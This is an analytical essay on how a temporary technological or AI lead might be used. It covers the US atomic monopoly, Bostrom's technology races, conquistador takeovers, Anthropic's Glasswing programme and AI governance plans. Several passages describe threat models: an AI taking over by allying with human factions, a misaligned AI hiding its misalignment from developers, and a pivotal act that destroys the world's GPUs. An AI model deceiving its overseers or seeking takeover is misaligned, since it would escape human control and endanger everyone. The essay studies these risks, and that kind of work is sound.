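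The essay *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* compares Russell with Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government. Einstein would have invited the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, gone ahead without it and kept trying to win it over. Russell's plan needed a threat that the West was prepared to carry out. When he told a London audience in December 1947 that Russia would probably acquiesce, the United States had about 32 bombs. He could not have known this, because the government did not release its figures for 1946 to 1961 until 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*.

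The evidence about the others is uneven. Churchill, who was out of office, hoped that the United States would use its monopoly, according to the International Churchill Society (2024), and Blackwell groups him with Russell as a supporter of the threat. One passage that writers cite against Szilard dates from the Second World War and concerns control of the world's uranium deposits, "if necessary by force". Von Neumann said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" But American Heritage dates this remark to 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

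Some military leaders wanted permission to strike first. In December 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended redefining aggression so that the United States could attack an enemy preparing to attack it. The Joint Chiefs passed the recommendation on to the White House and marked the relevant paragraphs as a decision for the president.

The most open calls for war came after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Time's *Background For War* reports that General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, offered to "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". The air force removed him from his post.

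### Why the United States did not strike

Quester argues that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. American leaders objected to striking first rather than to all killing of civilians, since the United States had already burned Japanese cities and dropped atomic bombs on two of them. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace".

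The small stockpile is a simpler explanation for why the United States did not attack in the early years. It works less well for late 1948 and 1949, and not at all for the 1950s, when the United States had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. Fear of losing Western Europe probably mattered throughout. Perkins mentions secret American plans for surprise attacks, including Broiler, but Gentile describes Broiler as a plan for fighting a war if one came, and says that preventive war never became official policy.

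A victory might not have lasted, either. Quester thought preventive war would have fallen far short of a "once-and-for-all solution" to nuclear weapons. Bombing could destroy reactors but not the knowledge of how to build them, so the United States would have had to police the Soviet Union, and eventually everyone else, indefinitely. American leaders seem to have understood early that their monopoly was temporary. Brown recounts that in November 1945 they declared jointly with Britain and Canada that no single country could keep such a monopoly.

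The side with a temporary lead must have a window in which it can act, know that it has one, and be willing to use it. In 1946 the United States had too few bombs to win a war. In early 1949 it could have done terrible damage, but its intelligence agency thought the monopoly would last at least another year. By 1950 some senior officials were ready to fight, but the monopoly had ended and the president refused.

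Someone else with the same lead might have used it. Another participant in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States would have turned down a gamble with even odds of world domination or destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk might accept it. A few people who expected to lose everything if they waited might accept it too. The monopoly is therefore good evidence about what an elected government will do with a lead, but much weaker evidence about anyone else.

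### Six technology races

The atomic bomb is one of six cases Bostrom used to estimate how far apart rivals in AI might be. For each technology, the table shows the lag he gives between the two superpowers and the time until a third country had it, which is calculated from the years he lists.

| Technology | Leader | Lag of the other superpower | Time until a third country had it |
|---|---|---|---|
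| Fission bomb | United States | 49 months | 7 years |
| Fusion bomb | United States | 36 months | 5 years |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union | 4 months | 8 years |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union | 1 month | 42 years |
| Intercontinental missile | United States | 4 months | 9 years |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States | 60 months | 9 years |

The median lag is 20 months, but several of the figures depend on what counts as having the technology. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion in August 1953, nine months after the first American one. Bostrom's figure of 36 months is the lag until the first true Soviet two-stage bomb, in November 1955. His figure of one month for human spaceflight is the lag until Alan Shepard's flight, which lasted fifteen minutes and did not reach orbit. An American first orbited the Earth ten months after Yuri Gagarin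 did. For intercontinental missiles, it is debatable which country led, since the Soviet Union made the first successful test flight in 1957.

The lags show that a superpower which already has the scientists and is willing to pay can usually catch up within five years. Spies and published research often helped, as did the first success, because it proved that the technology was possible. The last column shows how much longer a lead can last over countries that can't or won't make the same effort.

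The table doesn't show when each leader had enough of the technology to use it. For the atomic bomb, that took three years of the four-year lead. None of the six leads allowed one superpower to dominate the other, but six cases with the same two rivals are weak evidence about how often a lead is decisive. Even if the cases were independent and each lead had a 39% chance of being decisive, there would be about a one in twenty chance that none of them was.

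Bostrom thought that mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison to AI, since they need no new factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key encryption by the early 1970s. Academics found them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. The lead gave Britain no obvious power over anybody, but it shows that a secret lead in something like software can last for years when nobody else knows there is anything to copy.

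### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

In 2020 Kokotajlo wrote *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* to answer the view that nobody could take over the world without first having more power than everyone else combined. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World* puts Cortés's force in 1519 at 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon. Two years later he had taken Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. In Peru, Pizarro's men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa while an army of about 40,000 waited nearby. They executed him even after collecting an enormous ransom for him.

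Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers. By 1513 he had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, although Portugal was tiny and had no obvious technological advantage over India or the Middle East.

Historians give Spanish weapons only part of the credit for the conquests. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* also points to the conquerors' audacity and to divisions within both empires. In 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital and killed hundreds of his men. He came back with tens of thousands of local allies, many of them enemies or unwilling subjects of the Aztecs. By then he had also taken over most of a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. Smallpox killed thousands in the city, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the epidemic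 as much weight as Spanish arms and strategy. The Incas had just fought a civil war, and Pizarro also found local allies.

When readers in Grace's group pointed out that the conquistadors had allies, Kokotajlo answered that an AI would too. It might advise one side in a world war between human factions, and somehow be in charge when the war ended. He also noted that Afonso had succeeded without the help of disease. One reader replied that Afonso had mostly captured trading ports. This is a good objection, because it means the only case without an epidemic is also the only one without a conquered empire.

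Kokotajlo is right that the conquests are still relevant even though the Spanish had allies. The conquests show that a small group can direct a much larger force by offering people something they want. But the allies have to misjudge what will happen to them afterwards. Many of Cortés's allies expected to keep a favoured position, but came under Spanish rule as more settlers arrived and more epidemics followed. An AI company's potential allies can learn from this history. A rival company could also offer them an AI that was only a few weeks behind, an alternative that Cortés's allies lacked.

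The Spanish had few men but a large technological lead. The Aztecs could not have learned to make steel and gunpowder or bred a cavalry in two years, so Cortés had to worry only about being overwhelmed, which nearly happened. A present-day AI developer has much less time before others match it.

The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro show that a small group can take over, but not how likely it is to succeed, because we remember these cases for their success. Both men attacked without knowing whether they could win. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico.

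### An army sent back thirty years

Kokotajlo's argument about lead times relied partly on a thought experiment in which the Germany of 1939 appears in the Europe of 1910. Its tanks and aircraft would presumably win any battle they could reach, but keeping them supplied would be harder.

Kokotajlo answered that Germany would capture western Europe's factories before its supplies ran out. One reader replied that Germany's reserves of fuel and munitions would not have lasted that long, and that the industry of 1910 could not have replaced them in sufficient quantity or quality. Tsarist Russia could not have provided the goods that the Soviet Union sold to Germany until 1941, either. Kokotajlo eventually conceded that the reader might be right.

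In 1940 the German army defeated France in six weeks, so Kokotajlo may well be right about the first campaign. But that army could capture French petrol as it advanced, whereas France in 1910 had few motor vehicles and little petrol to take. Conquering the rest of the world would also have required fleets and years of supplies. Germany could therefore have lost its advantage before anyone copied its tanks. Cortés did not have this problem, because his men could eat local maize and fight beside local soldiers.

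The same reader drew a comparison with the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, when most of the serious weapons there came from a war that had ended in 1989. The Americans had plenty of fuel and still failed politically, so solving Germany's supply problem would not have guaranteed that it could control what it conquered.

The supply objection applies with more force to a group that gains its lead through an intelligence explosion than to an ordinary technological leader, whose suppliers have developed alongside it. A laboratory whose AI had made thirty years of progress in a few months would still have to rely on the previous year's factories, and might have designs for weapons that nobody could yet build or fuel.

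## Using a lead to protect others

A group can also use a temporary lead to protect people, but it still has to finish before others catch up. This is easiest to try with software, because repairing a program doesn't require new factories. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from the public and gave it to selected defenders first.

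### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners joined at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access, and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use of the model. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October it opened its strongest models to any security team that qualified for a wider scheme.

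The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported on 22 May, in its first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), that they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, went much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

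The backlog then grew. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 possible flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94%. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, many without an independent check, and knew of fixes for 629, or 12%.

The security company VulnCheck found an even lower figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), with only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Since early September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. The dashboard counts every fix that Anthropic knows about, including some that maintainers released without a public notice, which may explain part of the difference.

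Both figures leave out much of the programme, including whatever Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, because the public counts cover only open-source software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can work through reports from outsiders. In three weeks in May, business customers used a weaker Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers are known to have fixed in seven months of Glasswing.

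### Whether the defenders had enough time

Anthropic was alone in the lead for at most 23 days. *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, published by The Decoder, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the hardest problems in AISI's tests and Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted on 30 April that anyone could already buy access to GPT-5.5.

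Defenders still had an advantage. A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests and ban users, but it loses those powers once anyone can download the weights. AISI therefore measures "preparation time", the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Mythos Preview's lead left about five to seven months for preparation. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had come close to it by early September, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to a successor of Mythos Preview, were released on 4 November. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months, so they arrived slightly sooner than even the early end of its forecast.

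Most defenders got less time than this, because they did not have access from the beginning.

| Defenders | Start of access | Time before GLM-5.3 | Time before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 initial partners | 7 April or earlier | 5 months | 7 months |
| About 150 further organisations | June | 3 months | 5 months |
| Security teams in the wider scheme | October | None | 1 month |

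Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need tools like these. Glasswing's 200 or so members were at most about one in a thousand of them. Others could use GPT-5.5 from April, but with restrictions on what it would do.

In the basic inequality, let *A* be the time defenders need and *W* the preparation time. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and the software industry usually allows about another 45 days for users to install the update. So *A* was about two months for one flaw that somebody had already checked and reported, well below five months.

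*A* was far longer for the whole backlog. If maintainers kept fixing 629 flaws every seven months, they would need about four years to fix the other 4,458 that Anthropic had reported. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because Anthropic reported many of them recently and some aren't real flaws. For example, VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports. But thousands of possible flaws were still unchecked.

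The lead was therefore long enough for a well-staffed company that had access in April and could repair its own products, but too short for much of the open-source software those products depend on. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment also shows that a published fix can help an attacker before users receive it.

The damage Glasswing prevented is harder to estimate. Lambert (2026) writes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks started to become real in late October, when researchers disclosed a rush of critical flaws. Yet VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Attackers may have had little use for the rest, or defenders may have fixed them in time. Each repair helps even if the programme never finishes the others.

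Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws from the usual 90 days to 30 in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The change would give maintainers a stronger reason to hurry, but those who still couldn't keep up might see flaws in their software published before they had a fix.

### Spending a lead on safety

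Mythos Preview was dangerous mainly because of what people could do with it. A more capable system might also pursue aims of its own, and then its developer would need time to test it, find out what had gone wrong and perhaps train it again. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on this work and still be ahead. It may lose less than three months of its lead, because followers that copy its work have less to copy during that time.

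The AI Futures Project compared ways to use a lead to protect others in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* calls its scenario a recommendation, unlike *AI 2027*, which was a forecast. In the scenario, the American president faces five options, which Kokotajlo explained in an interview with Lawfare.

| Plan | What the United States does | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
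| D | Races as fast as it can | None |
| C | Slows down a little but stays ahead of China | A few months |
| B | Follows Plan C and also holds China back, by export controls, sabotage or even military strikes | Somewhat longer |
| A | Slows down together with China under a deal that both can verify | About ten years |
| S | Shuts development down under an international deal | The longest |

Plan C uses part of an American lead that Kokotajlo estimates at about six months. It has the great advantage of not needing China's consent. But no single company has a six-month lead, since the leading American developers are usually only weeks apart. If one of them stopped for three months, its American rivals would pass it. The government would have to slow them all down, or they would have to agree among themselves to slow down. Kokotajlo was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had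 signed a petition for the government to have the power to slow development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed it.

Kokotajlo's main objection to Plan C is that a few months are probably too short to solve alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says that "most things take more than three months" and gives three more specific reasons. A capable AI that knows it is misaligned might hide this until it no longer has to, so developers can't just test it, see the failure and fix it. They may also have to change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and each time they might have to stop and redo some of the training. Safer methods may also be inherently slower.

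The first reason is the strongest, because it explains why the quick repairs that work for ordinary software might not work here. None of the reasons shows how long the work would take, and nobody has measured that. Kokotajlo isn't sure that human researchers could finish in ten years. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each working 100 times as fast as a person, might do it in a few years. If the work took two months, Plan C would be enough and a deal with China would add much less. If it took two years, a leader following Plan C would use up its lead and then have to choose between releasing an unsafe system and letting China pass it.

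### Why the authors prefer a deal with China

Plan A removes the deadline by stopping the race. The United States and China would track almost all AI chips and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. Developers would publish their training methods and research, but not their model weights. In the scenario, companies in several countries catch up with the leader, AI stops improving for some years at about the level of the best human experts, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

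The United States would be giving up its lead on purpose. Kokotajlo thinks it should want to, because its own AI endangers it too and because a president or chief executive who controlled a superintelligence might end American democracy. China has reason to agree because it is behind, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that an enforced tie would improve its position.

Neither country would have to trust the other. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, since most are in large data centres and the makers' sales records would help inspectors trace many of the rest. It calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them. This roughly fits Kokotajlo's guess that ten times as many chips make research about three times as fast. By that rule, a country with 1.5% of the chips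 would do research at about an eighth of the speed, and a takeoff that would take one year with all the chips would take about eight.

The same rule makes a broken agreement very dangerous. If the world had 100 times as many chips when the agreement broke down, research would go ten times as fast, and a takeoff that would have taken a year could take five weeks. As a fail-safe, Plan A would have the two countries build new data centres so that each could have the other's destroyed if the deal collapsed. This would return both to roughly the number of chips they had when they signed.

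Some readers of AI Futures Project's announcement thought the plan relied too much on controlling chips. One wanted to restrict publication too, arguing that researchers who publish freely might discover a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that inspecting large data centres would then achieve little. Another replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method, each could secretly use it. The project answered that Plan A does try to slow the search for better methods, and that Plan S might prove better. Improvements in methods are a serious weakness in any long slowdown, because they reduce the number of chips needed to cheat.

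Long agreements are also hard to keep. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, though the American and Russian treaties on nuclear arms lasted for decades. The authors put the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at only 5% to 20%, and Kokotajlo thinks the plan would still carry about a 15% risk of total catastrophe. The authors prefer it because they think the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo has since said that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, which would begin as something close to Plan C.

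### Amodei's durable advantage

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" for keeping a lead in AI and trying to make it permanent. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply of chips, developing AI quickly and keeping chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to become militarily superior and would share the benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining rivals would eventually be better off accepting the same offer than competing.

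In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Amodei wrote that because AI can help build better AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he added that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, and that they could use part of it to build AI more carefully. This resembles the mildest version of Plan B. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it similarly argued that models like Mythos were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead".

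A coalition has a much better chance of outgrowing its rivals than one country does. The United States and its main allies already produce about half of world output. If AI let them grow at 30% a year for two years while everyone else grew at 3%, their share would rise to

$$\frac{(1.30/1.03)^2}{1+(1.30/1.03)^2} \approx 61\%.$$

If their economies doubled every year, it would reach 79%. The United States alone would reach only 35% or 56%. But rivals with nuclear weapons could still refuse the offer. Rapid growth and military superiority would also both take years to achieve, while the United States leads China by only months. The strategy therefore depends on export controls making the lead much longer, or on AI research speeding up so much that a few months are enough.

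The physicist Max Tegmark made the best-known criticism in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that developers are closer to building AI that outperforms people at everything than to knowing how to control it. If so, the coalition would be in a "suicide race" that both sides lose, whoever finishes first. He proposed that each country ban uncontrollable AI at home for its own safety and continue to build AI tools that people can control. Amodei also takes the risk of losing control seriously, so they disagree mainly about whether a democracy that races can still make its AI safe. Kokotajlo's doubts that alignment can be solved in a few months support Tegmark's view.

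Rivals may also act before they receive the offer. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that China and Russia might fear that an American superintelligence would undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders, and suggested that Amodei had more or less said this was the plan. That goes well beyond Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes isolating adversaries and bargaining with them. But the commitment problem applies to that approach too, so a promise to share the benefits might not reassure China.

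The strategy also assumes that the democracies stay democratic. Kokotajlo thinks this is far from certain, because superintelligence would be as useful in a domestic power struggle as against a foreign enemy. Amodei shares some of this concern, and in the 2026 essay he wanted firm bans on using AI for mass surveillance and propaganda at home. Those bans would have to hold while the coalition rushed to build systems that could be used to break them.

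### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the most pessimistic account of what a lead is for in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He assumed that an AI powerful enough to help protect others would kill everyone if its developers got alignment wrong. He argued that a careful leader can't prevent this by holding back, because chips are everywhere and methods keep spreading. He expected that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others could too, and that one of them would eventually build the dangerous system.

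Yudkowsky concluded that while only one or a few developers had such AI, somebody had to use it for a pivotal act. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He said this wasn't what he would actually do, and meant it only to show how drastic the act would have to be. He also argued that no weak act would be enough, because an AI too limited to be dangerous would also be too limited to stop every other developer.

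The argument has two conflicting requirements. The AI must be strong enough to overcome anyone who resists, and its developers must align it before the next developer catches up. If alignment takes longer than the lead lasts, no pivotal act is possible. Yudkowsky himself expected developers to fail at this.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in 2022 that even planning such an act could do harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions: Negative Consequences and Fallacious Arguments*, he imagined a laboratory that plans to use AI to shut down all other AI projects by force. Other laboratories and governments would have good reason to distrust it, so they would share less with it, race harder or try to stop it. Its employees might also distrust each other, since they would be working for people who intended to impose their will on the world. Both kinds of distrust could shorten the lead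 that the laboratory needed to carry out its plan.

Critch argued that even if the world needed to stop dangerous projects, one laboratory didn't have to do it. The laboratory could instead use its AI to show people how serious the danger was and to help governments develop ways to monitor chips. Governments could then use their public authority to enforce limits.

Christiano also rejected the search for a single decisive act. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, by advancing safety research, demonstrating the risks and limiting a dangerous AI's opportunities to grow. Glasswing is a modest example of the last of these, because a hostile AI can't use a flaw that has been repaired.

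Yudkowsky's premises suggest a reply to both. If other developers gain the ability to destroy the world within two years of the first, governments have at most that long to understand the demonstrations, negotiate and enforce limits everywhere. Partial protection also does little against an AI that needs to succeed only once. The reply is strong if superintelligence arrives suddenly and very few people see it coming. It is weaker if dangerous but limited systems arrive first, as Mythos Preview did, because governments then have some warning while people are still in control.

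A mistaken pivotal act also becomes more likely as more developers become able to attempt one. Suppose six developers, the first one and Yudkowsky's five others, each plan to act when they judge the danger great enough, and each has an independent 10% chance of judging this wrongly. The chance that at least one of them acts by mistake is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Requiring four of the six to agree would reduce that chance to about 0.1%, but getting agreement would take longer and the rule might block an act that was needed.

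Yudkowsky has since campaigned for a different plan. In a 2023 article in *Time*, he called for an international ban on large AI training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing illegal data centres if necessary. He and Nate Soares argued for a global ban again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A ban would need to be as effective as a pivotal act, but governments would decide on it openly, much as in Plan S.

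### If the lead is shorter than the leader believes

All four ways of using a lead depend on an estimate that may be wrong. They differ greatly in how long they take, how many people make the decision, and how bad a mistake would be.

| Use of the lead | Action time | Who decides | If the lead is too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving defenders early access | About two months for one flaw, years for the backlog | One company's leaders, unless the government intervenes | Some flaws stay open, but earlier repairs still help |
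| Slowing down for safety | Unknown, and more than a few months in Kokotajlo's view | A president, or the leaders of several companies | The leader falls behind or resumes with an unsafe system |
| Amodei's coalition | Years | Elected governments and the companies they work with | The coalition faces an equal rival that it has given reason to be hostile |
| A pivotal act | Weeks or months, after the developer has solved alignment | A few people in one laboratory | The act fails or starts a war, and the danger remains |

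Early access is by far the safest option when a lead is uncertain, because a developer can begin at once and stop without losing what it has achieved. It also needs the fewest people to agree, but the drawback is that Anthropic chose who could protect themselves first. The company did not have complete control, however. According to its website, the US government ordered it to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

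Slowing down is riskier, but a leader can limit the loss by watching its followers and resuming early. Amodei's coalition can't easily withdraw the threat it has made to its rivals. A laboratory that attempts a pivotal act can't back out once it has begun, so it would need the most accurate estimate of its lead. But its estimate would probably be one of the least accurate, because it would have to hide its plans from the people who could check them.

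A verified deal depends least on an accurate estimate of the lead. If China turned out to be three months behind instead of six, the United States would have less to offer in the negotiations, but inspectors could still verify the deal by counting chips. The deal could still fail for other reasons, above all if either government came to believe that it could win the race.
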